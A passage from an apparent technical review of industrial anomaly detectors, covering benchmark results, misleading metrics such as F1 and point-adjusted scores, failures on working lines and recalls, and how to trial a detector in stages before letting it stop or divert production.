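| 1 | EfficientAD | 0.872 | 14 of 17 | 3 on 38 good parts |
| 2 | EfficientAD | 0.760 | 10 of 10 | 10 on 39 good parts |
| 3 | PatchCore | 0.820 | 18 of 21 | 7 on 37 good parts |

The only detector that caught every defect had the lowest score in the table because it also flagged a quarter of the good parts. On the example line, it would raise about 2,560 false alarms a day, which would take about 43 hours to check at a minute each.

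The samples are also too small to justify an automatic response. Catching ten defects out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74 per cent, and three false alarms on 38 good parts are compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 19 per cent.

Other detectors varied even more between groups. CFlow, which estimates how probable an image's features are, caught 12 of the 17 defects in the first group and raised one false alarm. In the second group, judging by its scores, it flagged all 49 images, good and bad.

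Small changes to the images also altered the ranking. Converting them to greyscale raised CFlow's macro F1 in the second group from 0.170 to 0.728 but lowered it in the first from 0.863 to 0.423. At a higher resolution, a detector called Reverse Distillation came first in the second group with 0.824, narrowly ahead of EfficientAD. The researchers scored all these variants on the same ten defects, so the winner may have come first by chance.

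Some of the errors may come from the training images. Szklarzewski and colleagues ran the detectors on the supposedly good training images and removed any that at least six detectors flagged. After retraining, a detector called Dinomaly raised no false alarms in the first group, down from six, and caught 15 defects instead of 16. Other detectors got worse. CFlow's macro F1 in the third group, for example, fell from 0.721 to 0.309. The researchers therefore suggest reviewing flagged images selectively instead of removing them all.

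The researchers divided individual images, rather than whole trays, between training and testing, so the test doesn't measure performance on a new tray of parts. They also left out one tray, with 136 photographs, because its colouring and zoom differed from the others, although a working line would have to inspect such a tray.

BowTie's defects are gouges, nicks, chips, voids and embedded particles. It includes no examples of missing components, so a plant can't use these results to predict how well a detector would flag a missing bracket or screw.

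### Glue lines under changing light

At a Swedish car plant, a camera that checks lines of glue on sheet metal can shut down the equipment automatically. Many of its alarms are false, mostly because of uneven lighting, and maintenance staff then have to inspect the glue and restart the machine. Chen, Bandaru and colleagues (2025) tested 17 kinds of detector as possible replacements in *Comparison of Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection Models for Sheet Metal Glue Lines*.

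The researchers had about 300 images of each part, but very few showed real faults, so they made faulty images by warping the glue line in an image editor. On Part 1, which they considered moderately difficult, a detector called STFPM reached an AUROC of 0.985. It also passed all the good images that the existing camera had wrongly flagged. The plant keeps its false-alarm rate confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how many stops this would prevent.

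Part 16 is harder because its brightness varies widely. The existing camera's false-alarm rate on it is five times the rate on Part 1, and most of the new detectors also did badly.

| Detector | AUROC, Part 1 | AUROC, Part 16 |
|---|---|---|
| STFPM (smaller version) | 0.985 | 0.508 |
| EfficientAD | 0.981 | 0.296 |
| PatchCore | 0.944 | 0.601 |
| DRAEM | 0.934 | 0.093 |
| FastFlow (CaiT version) | 0.837 | 0.927 |

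An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector usually gave good images higher scores than faulty ones. The artificial faults may partly explain this, since a slightly warped glue line in a well-lit image could easily score lower than a sound line in an overexposed one. FastFlow was among the weaker detectors on Part 1 but the best on Part 16, so a plant that chose one detector for all its parts after testing Part 1 would have chosen badly.

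These failures hardly affected the F1 scores. Every detector scored above 0.9 on Part 1, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a strong balance between precision and recall. But a simple baseline called DFKDE scored 0.943 with an AUROC of only 0.13. A rule that flagged every image would get the same F1 if about 89 per cent of the test images were faulty. Its precision would be 0.892 and its detection rate 1, so

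F1 = 2 × 0.892 × 1 / (0.892 + 1) = 0.943

The F1 score doesn't count good products that are correctly passed, so a detector that flags every product as faulty can score well when most test cases are faulty. On a real line, that detector would stop production for every product.

Pixel AUROC, another common measure, can be just as misleading. It measures how well a detector ranks individual pixels instead of whole images, and most pixels are background that is easy to rank below a defect. The detector DFM had a pixel AUROC of 0.986 on Part 1, but its AUROC for whole images was 0.32. In an example from MVTec AD reported by Szklarzewski and colleagues, PatchCore reached a pixel AUROC of 0.989 on a metal nut, although the area it marked and the true defect shared only 67 per cent of their combined area.

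Speed was less of a problem. The detectors took between 0.09 and 0.3 seconds per image on a powerful graphics card. The existing camera takes ten images at each control point, so the slowest detector would need about three seconds for a decision.

### Fastening errors at Ford

Flynn, Giannetti and Van Dijk (2023) published full counts of correct and incorrect decisions in *Anomaly Detection of DC Nut Runner Processes in Engine Assembly*. They studied two electric tools, one automated and one handheld, that tighten nuts on Ford engines and record the torque, or turning force, throughout.

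Flagging unusual torque records isn't enough to find faults, because many faulty records resemble each other or look much like normal ones. Workers also pause between stages of tightening, which shifts the rest of the record in time. The best method tested reduced each record to two numbers, learned which combinations were normal, and flagged all other records.

Ford's data analysts counted any unusual record as an anomaly, while its engineers counted only those that would send the part for inspection or repair. The researchers therefore added a label, "Anomaly No Concern", for unusual records that needed no action. Three experts labelled the data.

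| | Automated tool | Handheld tool |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 67 of 67 | 18 of 26 |
| Harmless anomalies flagged | 69 of 100 | 9 of 37 |
| Normal records flagged | 26 of 1,000 | 21 of 1,000 |

On the automated tool, the detector raised 95 false alarms on 1,100 sound fastenings, a rate of 8.6 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of them came from harmless anomalies. For the handheld tool, the table shows 30 false alarms, but the researchers list 40. The figure of 30 is probably correct, because with 40 their counts add up to ten more records than the test set contained.

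Real faults made up less than 1 per cent of the records the experts labelled, but almost 6 per cent of the automated tool's test set. If 1 per cent of fastenings were faulty, the detector's precision would be between 10 and 28 per cent, depending on how often workers or machines did something odd but harmless. At the example costs, stopping the line requires a precision of at least 25 per cent, so the frequency of these harmless anomalies could determine whether to stop it.

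Catching all 67 faults would normally support a detection rate of at least 95 per cent, but the evidence is weaker here because the experts identified faults from the same torque records that the detector used. If a nut was loose but its record looked normal, the experts and the detector would both have missed it. The researchers also chose settings by F1 score, which requires labelled faults, and they describe no labelled faults outside the test sets. If they tuned the detector on the test data, its results on new fastenings would probably be worse.

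The method was still far better than the one Ford used in its trial, which caught 4 of the 67 faults on the automated tool and 4 of the 26 on the handheld one. *Machine Learning Detects Fastening Errors* (Van Dijk, 2026) summarises the work for engineers but adds no error rates from the working line.

### The same disturbances on a simulator and a real plant

Researchers often test sensor-based detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compares results from this simulator with results from a real test facility that circulates sodium through pipes. The simulator has 53 data channels and the sodium loop has 143.

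Blakely, of Argonne National Laboratory, altered recordings of normal operation to imitate cyberattacks. In one disturbance a sensor slowly drifts, and in another the flow starts to oscillate. Blakely generated the disturbances the same way for both plants and scaled them to each sensor's range. The main results use disturbances that depart clearly from normal operation but stay within the allowed range, so they would not trigger a simple limit alarm.

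Each detector was allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 0.1 per cent. At one decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, that is about three false alarms a day. The table gives the share of disturbed readings that the best detector of each type flagged.

| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, sodium loop | Neural, simulator | Neural, sodium loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow oscillation | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
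| Small changes to settings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Related sensors shifted together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Growing sensor noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Old readings replayed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The classical detectors use older statistical methods, such as measuring how far a reading departs from the usual relationships between sensors. They kept their perfect scores on five of the seven disturbances. The neural detectors, an autoencoder and a forecasting network, flagged at most 12 per cent of readings on the real facility. The comparison favours the classical group because Blakely took the best of four classical detectors but the best of only two neural ones. A plant that ran all four classical detectors to get these results could have up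 to 12 false alarms a day instead of three.

An operator can notice a disturbance even when few of its readings are flagged. An oscillation that lasts an hour covers 120 readings, so flagging 6 per cent of them would produce about seven alarms, and an operator might well respond to those. For an automatic stop, the plant would need to know when the first alarm came, which Blakely doesn't report.

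Which faults a detector misses also depends on what it measures. One of the classical detectors looks for changes from one reading to the next. It did no better than chance when a disturbance shifted the readings by a constant amount, because the differences between readings stayed the same. When a sensor froze at an extreme value, this detector ranked the frozen readings as less suspicious than normal ones, because a frozen sensor is unusually steady. Another classical detector, which compares levels, ranked every frozen reading as more suspicious than the normal ones.

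No detector caught replayed readings, which are real recordings of normal operation. A factory camera that kept sending an old picture of a good product would cause the same problem. Checking that each picture is new would help more than a better anomaly detector.

The detectors' ranking carried over from the simulator to the real facility better than their detection rates did. At the 0.1 per cent budget, about 22 per cent of detector pairs ranked in opposite order in the two settings. The evidence for this agreement is modest, because its statistical significance depended on how Blakely combined the results. A plant could use a simulator to shortlist detectors, but would have to measure their error rates on its own equipment.

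Blakely set thresholds on the detectors' training data, so the budget of three false alarms a day may not hold on new data, just as the monitors in *RESCUE* exceeded their target on new attempts. Blakely also added the disturbances after recording, so the control system never reacted to them as it would in a running plant. The two facilities run different processes, so the drop in detection may come from that difference rather than from the simulation.

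Both facilities also run continuously, and the sodium loop was in a steady state in 96.4 per cent of its labelled segments. An assembly line, by contrast, stops, restarts and changes products many times a day. Blakely thinks neural detectors might do better than classical ones in a plant that often changes state, but the recordings contain too few changes to test this.

Other evidence suggests that simulator results are too optimistic. According to Blakely, a 2026 benchmark led by Fabian Hartung tested 26 neural and four classical methods on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and two pilot plants. Average scores on the pilot plants were far below those commonly published for the simulator, and no method was consistently best. The benchmark used each plant's own process faults, so the drop isn't limited to artificial attacks.

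### How time-series scores can flatter a detector

An earlier study by the same group suggests why simulator scores are so high. *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (Hartung, Franks and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 neural methods, whose F1 scores ranged from 0.907 to 0.970. One of the 27, a network deliberately left untrained, came eleventh.

Eight of the methods, including the untrained network, had the same F1 score, 0.9333. A rule that flagged every reading would get this score if seven-eighths of the readings were faulty. Hartung and colleagues don't give the share of faulty readings, but the repeated score suggests that several methods did no better than this rule. They used the threshold that gave each method its best F1, which could be one that flags every reading.

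A scoring practice called point adjustment can inflate the results further. In time-series tests, a fault usually lasts for many readings, and if the detector flags any one of them, the researcher counts them all as detected. This is reasonable because a single alarm may be enough to alert an operator, but the researcher still counts false alarms one reading at a time.

Suppose a recording has 1,000 readings, and a single fault lasts for 100 of them. A detector that flags 1 per cent of readings at random would flag about one faulty reading and nine normal ones.

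| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty readings counted as detected | 1 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| False alarms | 9 | 9 |
| Precision | 10% | 92% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The detector's F1 rises from 0.02 to 0.96 even though it has learned nothing. It has a 63 per cent chance of hitting a fault of this length at least once by accident, and the chance is higher for longer faults.

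Stricter versions give credit for the whole fault only if the detector flags a minimum share of the fault's readings, such as 20 per cent. Another solution is to count events instead of readings. The random detector would then have one detected fault and nine false alarms, for a precision of 10 per cent. Counting events also suits a plant's decisions, because each alarm sets off one response. The plant should add a deadline, so that an alarm on the ninetieth reading doesn't count as a success if the product left the station at the twentieth.

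Counting every reading separately has the opposite problem. In this example, a detector that raises one prompt alarm per fault, and no false alarms, would have a detection rate of only 1 per cent, even though that one alarm would be enough to trigger an automatic stop.

### How many known faults a detector needs for training

Most of the detectors discussed so far learned from normal cases alone. A plant that has collected some faulty examples could also use them for training. To find out when this helps, Wheat and colleagues compared 14 detectors on two simulated problems, one with two measurements per product and one with ten. The training sets had between 1,000 and 10,000 cases.

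Detectors trained only on normal cases did best in every setting with 20 or fewer known faults, while detectors that also learned from faults did best with 50 or more. The switch happened between 25 and 50 faults, depending on the problem and the size of the training set. With ten measurements, a hybrid did best from 40 faults upward. It feeds the scores of normal-only detectors into a model trained on labelled examples. Adding more normal cases made little difference.

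Because the researchers had designed the data, they could also calculate the results of an ideal detector. Its AUROC was 99 per cent on both problems, but at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent it missed 7.4 per cent of faults in one problem and 15 per cent in the other. More training could not have removed those misses because some faulty products had the same measurements as good ones, so a plant in that position needs a better sensor.

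Choosing between detectors is risky when faults are scarce. Wheat and colleagues picked the detector with the best AUROC in cross-validation, then tested it on new data. With 1,000 training cases, five of them faulty, its AUROC on the two-measurement problem could fall by as much as 48 percentage points from its cross-validation score, after excluding the worst 2.5 per cent of simulations. With 10,000 cases and 50 faults, the fall was about 4 points. Missed-fault rates were harder to predict than AUROC.

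The exact numbers may not apply to a real line. In the simulation, new faults came from the same distribution as the known ones, but a factory may face a kind of fault that nobody has seen before, and examples of old faults would then be less useful. The researchers also used known faults to choose settings for the normal-only detectors, which helped those detectors somewhat.

A plant with few faults also has to decide whether to use them for training or for testing. Suppose it has 60 examples of one fault. If it trains on 40, it has 20 left for testing, and catching all 20 would support a detection rate of only 86 per cent. If it trains on normal cases alone, it can test on all 60, and catching them all would support a rate of 95 per cent. When the detector will trigger an automatic response, the stronger test may matter more than a slightly better detector.

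## What happened on working production lines

A working line, unlike recordings, can show whether an alarm stopped a robot in time and how many faults the detector missed. Few companies publish either result. The most detailed account comes from Neuromeka's own staff.

### 108 motors in five hours

Kim and colleagues ran the cable station on Neuromeka's production line until it had made 108 motors. This took 5 hours 10 minutes, not counting three pauses. A normal cycle lasted 159 seconds, compared with 141 for an experienced worker.

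Two of the 324 cable insertions failed, both in the same way. The tip of the cable landed on the edge of the hole, and the robot kept pushing until the bent cable snapped in. The cable and gripper then vibrated, and for a moment the cable was fully inserted. The network that controls the robot also estimates the chance that the insertion has succeeded, and the robot stops pushing once this exceeds 0.95. The robot stopped during the vibration, and the cable then settled partly out of the hole.

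Workers found both failures in their routine quality checks and repaired each in about 47 seconds. Kim and colleagues report that 99.4 per cent of insertions passed. Both failures involved the black cable, and each motor has only one, so two motors were faulty and 98.1 per cent of motors passed. With two failures in 324 insertions, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.9 per cent of insertions.

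One automatic response worked during the run. Three insertions exceeded their time limit, and each time the robot retried with a new cable.

The three pauses had simpler causes. Solder jammed in the feeder once, and twice a worker forgot to load cables into the holder. No monitor checked whether the cables were there.

### The monitors Neuromeka added afterwards

After the run, the engineers tested each of their eight monitors in 60 trials, some normal and some with a fault they had introduced on purpose.

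| What the monitor checks | Automatic response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion ended too early | Keep inserting until the success signal lasts 0.5 seconds | 100% |
| Insertion over its time limit | Discard the cable and retry | 100% |
| Wrong motor size, lamp failure, feeder error | Stop | 100% each |
| Foreign object or upside-down motor | Stop | 98.3% |
| Missing or wrong cable | Stop | 96.7% |
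| Failed solder joint | Stop | 78% |

Kim and colleagues call these scores detection rates, but they cover both normal and faulty trials, and the paper doesn't report false alarms separately. The type of error matters for the cable monitor, which made two errors in 60 trials. Suppose half the trials were normal. If both errors were false alarms, the false-alarm rate would be about 7 per cent, and a robot that checked every cable would stop needlessly about 22 times in 324 insertions. If both were missed faults, the monitor might never stop the robot needlessly, but it would overlook one missing cable in 15. Even with no errors in 60 trials, the true error rate could be nearly 5 per cent.

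The solder monitor scored badly because it reuses the insertion detector to check soldering. After soldering, the robot releases the clamp. A cable without solder then drops back into its hole and looks fully inserted, which triggers the alarm. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the detector here with a classifier trained on solder joints. Until then, the line depends on workers who inspect finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes. The robot makes about five motors between inspections, so a worn soldering tip could spoil about that many before anyone noticed.

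Waiting half a second to confirm each insertion would have added as much as 162 seconds to the run, while repairing the two failures took 94 seconds. The wait is still probably worthwhile, because it uses a robot's time instead of a worker's and because a loose cable might not always be caught. The paper reports no production run with the new monitors switched on, so nobody outside the company knows how often they stop the robot unnecessarily.

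### Error rates from other lines

*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) reports both error rates for a system that inspects components. On an evaluation set, its neural networks caught all 104 faulty components but also flagged 159 of 276 good ones. The researchers then added ten rules, based on the manufacturer's written procedures and acceptance criteria, to decide which detections should count. With these rules, the system still caught every faulty component, and false alarms fell to 30, or 10.9 per cent of the good components.

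The system caught all 104 faults, which supports a detection rate of at least 97 per cent. But on the example line, its false-alarm rate of 10.9 per cent would send about 1,090 good units a day to the side station, and checking them at a minute each would take about 18 hours. The plant could use the system to choose products for a quick automatic recheck, but not to stop the line.

The errors may also be concentrated in one product. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a pilot on a working line at Silverline, which makes kitchen appliances. A camera on a robot arm looked for defects with an accuracy of about 85 per cent, and most of its errors were false alarms on the white version of a cooker hood. The average accuracy doesn't show how the system performs on each version, so Silverline would need separate error rates. If those were low enough for the other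 versions, it could let the system automatically divert the hoods it flags in those versions and leave the white ones to people.

On the pharmaceutical filling line that Ferrari and colleagues studied, the detector had to do at least as well as human inspectors on the same test products. This is a sensible standard for a detector that will replace inspectors, but the scoring was generous. The detector inspected each product ten times, and its result counted as correct if it was right at least seven times. A defective vial that it recognised in only seven of ten inspections would therefore count as caught, but a line that inspected each vial once would miss such a vial three times in ten. A plant should score the detector on the number of inspections each product will get on the line.

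### Missing parts that passed an automated check

Recall reports describe faults that were not caught in production. Car makers and their suppliers file these reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V315* (2026), Tesla recalled 14,575 Model Y cars that might lack a certification label, which gives weight limits among other things. Tesla estimated that 45 per cent of them, about 6,600 cars, had the defect. A camera system was supposed to check that each car had its label, but Tesla found it was "performing inconsistently". The cars were built over 17 months, and Tesla discovered the problem when a routine audit at the Fremont factory found one car without a label. Tesla knew of no crashes or warranty claims related to the defect.

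A small audit can find a failure this large. If 45 per cent of the cars in a group have no label, checking five cars at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The camera system may have worked properly for long periods, so checking a few cars every day would be safer than checking many once a year.

The same kind of audit is nearly useless for measuring a low escape rate. The example line's detector passes almost 20,000 units every two days, and one of them is a missed fault. Auditing 100 passed units a day would find one missed fault about every 200 days.

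NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-011* describes how a vision system failed to detect missing internal components in airbag inflators made by Joyson, and the line finished the inflators. The problem could not be seen from outside before the airbag deployed. *Incorrect components in air bag inflator* (2022) reports that an interruption in production may have left 15 inflators with missing or duplicate parts.

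If an alarm automatically stops a robot after it has inserted a part, the restarted program may insert a second one or skip the next. A plant that lets a detector stop the line should therefore set aside or recheck every unit that was partway through assembly, and include this in the cost of a stop.

The seat maker Adient traced a missing part in a seat recliner, a small toothed segment, to a weakness in a sensor check. The sensor checked every recliner for the segment but was not set up to recognise when it was tilted, as a badly adjusted gripper sometimes left it. If the carriers that move the recliners along the line collided, a tilted segment could fall out after the check and before the next part covered it. The cables at Neuromeka came loose in a similar way. To find this weakness in advance, a plant would have to test the sensor with tilted segments as well as missing ones. Alternatively,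 it could check again just before the next part goes on.

These cases don't give an escape rate, because the reports omit how many faults the same checks caught. They do show that an automated check can fail for a long time without anyone noticing if nobody looks at the products it passes.

### Unfamiliar conditions at EDF

Vautier, Caron and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Production*, report on a detector that has been used daily at EDF, France's largest electricity producer, rather than on a factory line. Each day it compares forecasts of how power plants and reservoirs will operate the next day with up to three years of history, then emails experts a short report of the most abnormal cases.

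Before EDF introduced the ranking, the main problem was the number of alarms. Experts said that ranking the alarms and showing only the top ones made their work more manageable, but Vautier and colleagues don't say how many alarms there were before or after, or how many real problems were ranked too low to appear in the report. An assembly line can't copy the method directly, because it has to act on a product before the rest of the day's scores are available. It can only raise the threshold, which also means detecting fewer faults.

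Most of the false alarms came from conditions unlike those in the training data. To measure the effect, the researchers trained the detector on a mixture of thermal and hydroelectric data and tested it on a separate thermal dataset. Its score for combined precision and detection rate, averaged over all thresholds, fell by about a third. Part of that drop may have occurred because anomalies were rarer in the thermal dataset, which by itself lowers precision. They made up 2.1 per cent of the labelled days there, compared with 5.3 per cent in the mixed dataset. The size of the drop is also uncertain because the thermal dataset contained only 12 anomalies.

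In a factory, the equivalent would be a new product version, a different supplier or a changed lamp. A plant can plan for most of these changes and switch off automatic responses for the affected products until it has remeasured the false-alarm rate.

EDF's experts accept or reject each alarm in the report, and the company uses their decisions to retrain the detector. This should reduce false alarms, but the detector still won't learn from anomalies left out of the report. Adding a few randomly chosen low-ranked forecasts to the report each day would give the experts a chance to find some of these anomalies.

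### Letting quality engineers correct the detector

Retraining a detector takes time and specialists. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, propose letting quality engineers correct it themselves, with immediate effect. They use PatchCore, which compares each image with stored patches from normal images. When an engineer marks a false alarm as normal, the program adds patches from that image to the store, so similar products then get lower anomaly scores.

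The researchers simulated the engineer's corrections with the correct labels from MVTec AD. They let the detector learn from some test images and measured it on others. When the detector started with only ten normal images, corrections improved the AUROC in 12 of the 15 product categories and significantly harmed none. With a full training set, the results were more mixed.

| Category, full training set | AUROC before | After adding all patches | After adding only unfamiliar patches |
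|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 0.826 | 0.972 | 0.927 |
| Metal nut | 0.900 | 0.998 | 0.989 |
| Pill | 0.928 | 0.905 | 0.935 |
| Grid | 0.866 | 0.819 | 0.835 |

In the categories that got worse, the detector still improved on the images used for corrections. An engineer who checked only those images would have thought the corrections were working. Adding only patches that differed enough from the stored ones removed most of the harm, except in the grid category.

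The method can teach the detector what is normal but not how to catch the faults it misses. To correct missed faults, the program deletes stored patches that resemble the defect. On the toothbrush images, this had almost no effect, and a version that targeted the deletions more precisely cut the AUROC from 0.81 to about 0.55. The deleted patches had also been helping the detector recognise good products.

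A wrong label could do serious damage on a new line. The store built from ten images holds 78 patches, and one defective image marked as normal can add as many as 784 more. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated engineer never mislabels an image, and say the method needs a trial with real experts.

Each correction also changes the error rates that the plant has already tested. Until the store reaches its size limit, adding patches can lower the scores of both good and faulty products but cannot raise them. With a fixed threshold, corrections therefore reduce false alarms but may let more faults through. Abbas and colleagues recalculate the threshold after each correction so that about 10 per cent of the normal images in the review set score above it. This changes both error rates again, and a 10 per cent false-alarm rate would mean about 1,000 false alarms a day on the example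 line.

The amount of retesting after a correction should depend on what the alarm does. If it only advises a worker, the correction can take effect immediately. If it moves a gate or stops a robot, engineers can correct a copy of the detector while the tested version stays in control. At the end of the shift, they can run the copy on stored images that nobody has used for corrections, including recent good products and seeded faults of every important type. Testing 1,050 good images and 59 faulty ones would take about five and a half minutes at 0.3 seconds each. The copy should take over only if it passes on both the good and the faulty images.

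The stored images need replacing from time to time. If engineers keep adjusting the detector until it passes the same test, it may pass by chance. They also can't tell from old images whether the camera or the products have changed since.

### Why the outcome disappears when the system acts

Suppose a monitor on a cable station raises 100 alarms, and the robot responds to each by pulling the cable back and trying again. Without the retries, 20 of the insertions would have failed. The retries prevent 17 of those failures, so the log shows 100 alarms and three failed insertions. The other 97 alarms consist of 80 false alarms and 17 prevented failures, but both end with a good motor and look the same in the log. An engineer could therefore read all 97 as false alarms or all 97 as prevented failures.

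Retraining on this log would make the problem worse. If the program treats every alarm followed by a good product as false, it will learn to ignore the warnings that prevented defects.

Some responses to an alarm preserve the evidence of whether it was correct. When the line diverts a unit for a suspected missing screw, a worker at the side station can check whether the screw is there. A retry, a change of settings or an early repair can remove the evidence along with the fault, although a technician can sometimes examine the replaced part.

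Engineers at Rockwell Automation report in Circuits Assembly that they first tried to forecast when nozzles would fail on machines that use suction to place components on circuit boards. The forecasts often flagged a feeder that needed refilling or a misalignment that the machine could correct itself. The engineers counted these as false alarms because no technician was needed.

The engineers replaced the forecasts with a score for each nozzle. The score rises by up to 1 in each period when rejects are getting worse and falls by 2 when they clearly improve. The system alerts a technician when the score reaches 5 and total rejects are high enough. The alert names the nozzle, so the technician can bring the right part. The engineers say repairs that typically took 45 minutes now take 15 or less. They don't report how many alerts were false or how many failing nozzles the score missed, so the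 time saved per repair isn't enough to judge whether the alerts were worthwhile overall.

Human inspection doesn't always show which alarms were false either. In *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025), the detector missed 6 of 96 defective parts, but most of its apparent false alarms turned out to be real, faint defects that inspectors had labelled as good. If researchers re-examine only the images that a detector flags, however, every label they change will improve its score. They should also re-examine a random sample of the images it passed, which may contain defects that both the inspectors and the detector missed.

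### Shadow running, seeded faults and withheld actions

In shadow running, the plant logs the detector's alarms but doesn't act on them, so it can still see how each product turns out. Every product goes through the normal process and the existing inspection, and the plant compares the results with the log. Workers shouldn't see the alarms, because they might act on them. The log should also record when each alarm came and when the product passed the last point where a gate could have diverted it, so that the plant can discount alarms that came too late.

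Kim and colleagues used recordings from a working line to compare rules for slowing or stopping the robot when people come near. They recorded laser scans and robot movements while ten motors were being made, then calculated the delay each rule would have caused. Their neural network would have added about 9 per cent to production time, compared with 23 per cent for a rule that stopped the robot whenever anything came within 20 cm of the table. The comparison assumes that people would have moved in the same way under both rules. It doesn't show that either is safe, and the researchers say the network is a prototype without safety certification.

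Shadow running can't test the response, since no gate moves and no robot stops. To test it, the plant can send units with deliberate faults down the live line. It might remove a bracket from a numbered unit, send the unit through among normal products, and see whether it ends up at the side station. The test fails if the detector misses the fault, the message arrives late or the gate jams. Someone has to track each test unit and remove it afterwards, with a second check before shipping in case it gets through.

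Neither method shows what would have happened to a real product if the system hadn't acted. *RESCUE* tested this by restarting simulations from the same point, which a factory can't do. A plant can instead take no action on some alarms, chosen at random. Because the choice is random, the alarms that get a response and those that don't should otherwise be alike on average.

Suppose the cable station does this with 400 alarms, half of them followed by a retry.

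| | Retry | No retry |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 200 | 200 |
| Failed insertions | 6 | 40 |
| Failure rate | 3% | 20% |

The 20 per cent is the precision, P, measured without the action affecting the result. The difference of 17 percentage points is the share of alarms for which a retry prevents a failure, or P × q in the earlier formula. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 23 points. Retrying is therefore likely to save money if a retry costs less than about a tenth as much as a failed insertion.

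The experiment would cause about 34 extra failures. At Neuromeka's 47 seconds per repair, fixing them would take about 27 minutes, a short time to spend finding out whether the response is worth having. The experiment would be unacceptable if the failures could injure someone, damage a machine or reach a customer. The method is suitable only where a later inspection reliably catches the fault and repair is cheap. Elsewhere, plants have to rely on shadow running and seeded faults.

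### A trial in stages

On the example line, with 10,000 units a day and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the manufacturer could give the detector authority gradually while keeping the existing inspection in place throughout.

| Stage | What an alarm does | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Adds an entry to the log | Two weeks covering every product and shift, with no shift above 1.5% false alarms |
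| Advice | Tells a worker, who decides whether to divert the unit | The side station can handle the number of units, and its findings match the shadow results |
| Limited diversion | Diverts one product on one shift | At least 28 of 30 seeded units reach the side station |
| Full diversion | Diverts all products on all shifts | Three months without a withdrawal, and a successful test with an emptied parts feeder |
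| Limited stopping | Stops the line after three alarms in a row, at most once a shift | None, because this is the most authority it gets |

If the whole response works for 28 of 30 seeded units, that is evidence that it works at least 80 per cent of the time. A system that works 95 per cent of the time would pass this test about four times in five. This evidence is enough to allow diversion on this line because the old inspection still catches what the detector misses, but it would not be enough to justify removing the inspection.

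During limited diversion, the plant could also take no action on one alarm in ten. Results from the old inspection would then show whether diversion catches faults that the inspection would have missed or only catches the same faults earlier. If it only catches them earlier, diversion saves the cost of later rework but prevents few escapes, and the plant should use that smaller saving in its calculations.

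The plant should decide in advance what would make it stop letting the detector act on the line, because after months without trouble its managers may be inclined to explain away a warning sign. The limits in the table assume that errors occur independently, but real errors cluster, so the plant should adjust the limits to the variation it saw in shadow running.

| Warning sign | How often chance alone would cause it | Response |
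|---|---|---|
| Three misses among the last ten seeded units | About 1% of such groups of ten | Return to advice |
| More than 60 false alarms in a shift, when 33 are normal | Almost never | Return to advice and check for drift |
| Fewer than 10 alarms in a shift, when 36 are normal | Almost never | Inspect by hand and check the camera |
| Two needless stops in a week | About once in 400 weeks | Withdraw the authority to stop |
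| New product, lamp, camera or detector version | Not applicable | Return to shadow running for the affected products |

With five seeded units a week, the plant would collect a group of ten every fortnight. If the detection rate had fallen to 50 per cent, a group would trigger the warning about 95 per cent of the time. A fall to 85 per cent would be much harder to notice, and the plant would need to add up results over several months to detect it.

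There is a minimum number of alarms because drift can make a detector stop raising them. People soon complain about a detector that flags everything, but if a camera sends the same picture all day, they may take the lack of alarms as a sign of excellent production.

A plant that withdraws a tool's authority also needs another way to do the tool's job. At Tesla's Texas factory, workers began checking labels by hand on 21 April 2026, and the company didn't fix the scanning tool there until 7 May. A plant that had reassigned its inspectors and dismantled its side station would have had to choose between stopping production and shipping unchecked products for those 16 days.

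## Whether a person who checks the alarm makes fewer errors

Many plants have a person check an alarm before anyone or anything responds to it. A worker may have information that isn't available to the detector, such as that today's brackets are shinier than yesterday's. The worker can also catch some of the detector's errors, as long as they don't make the same ones. Some laws require human oversight in any case.

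However, people take time to check alarms, and some lines move too fast for that. The pharmaceutical filling line that Ferrari and colleagues studied allows half a second per decision, while workers in a Siemens experiment took about five seconds per image. If a gate can divert the product first, a person can check it afterwards without holding up the line. People may also respond slowly or not at all after many false alarms (alarm fatigue), or accept the machine's prediction without checking it (over-reliance).

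### False alarms do more damage than misses

Researchers distinguish two kinds of trust in an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means assuming nothing is wrong when it is silent. In theory, false alarms reduce only compliance, and missed faults reduce only reliance.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. The gauge did so in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no help and another had a perfect voice alert. A third group's alert caught every fault but sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The last group's alert never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 faults. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

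The published rates of agreement between students and alerts give these approximate counts per student:

| Alert | Its own errors | Faults the student missed | Student's false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Many false alarms | 32 | 3 | 12 |
| Many missed faults | 32 | 2 | 7 |

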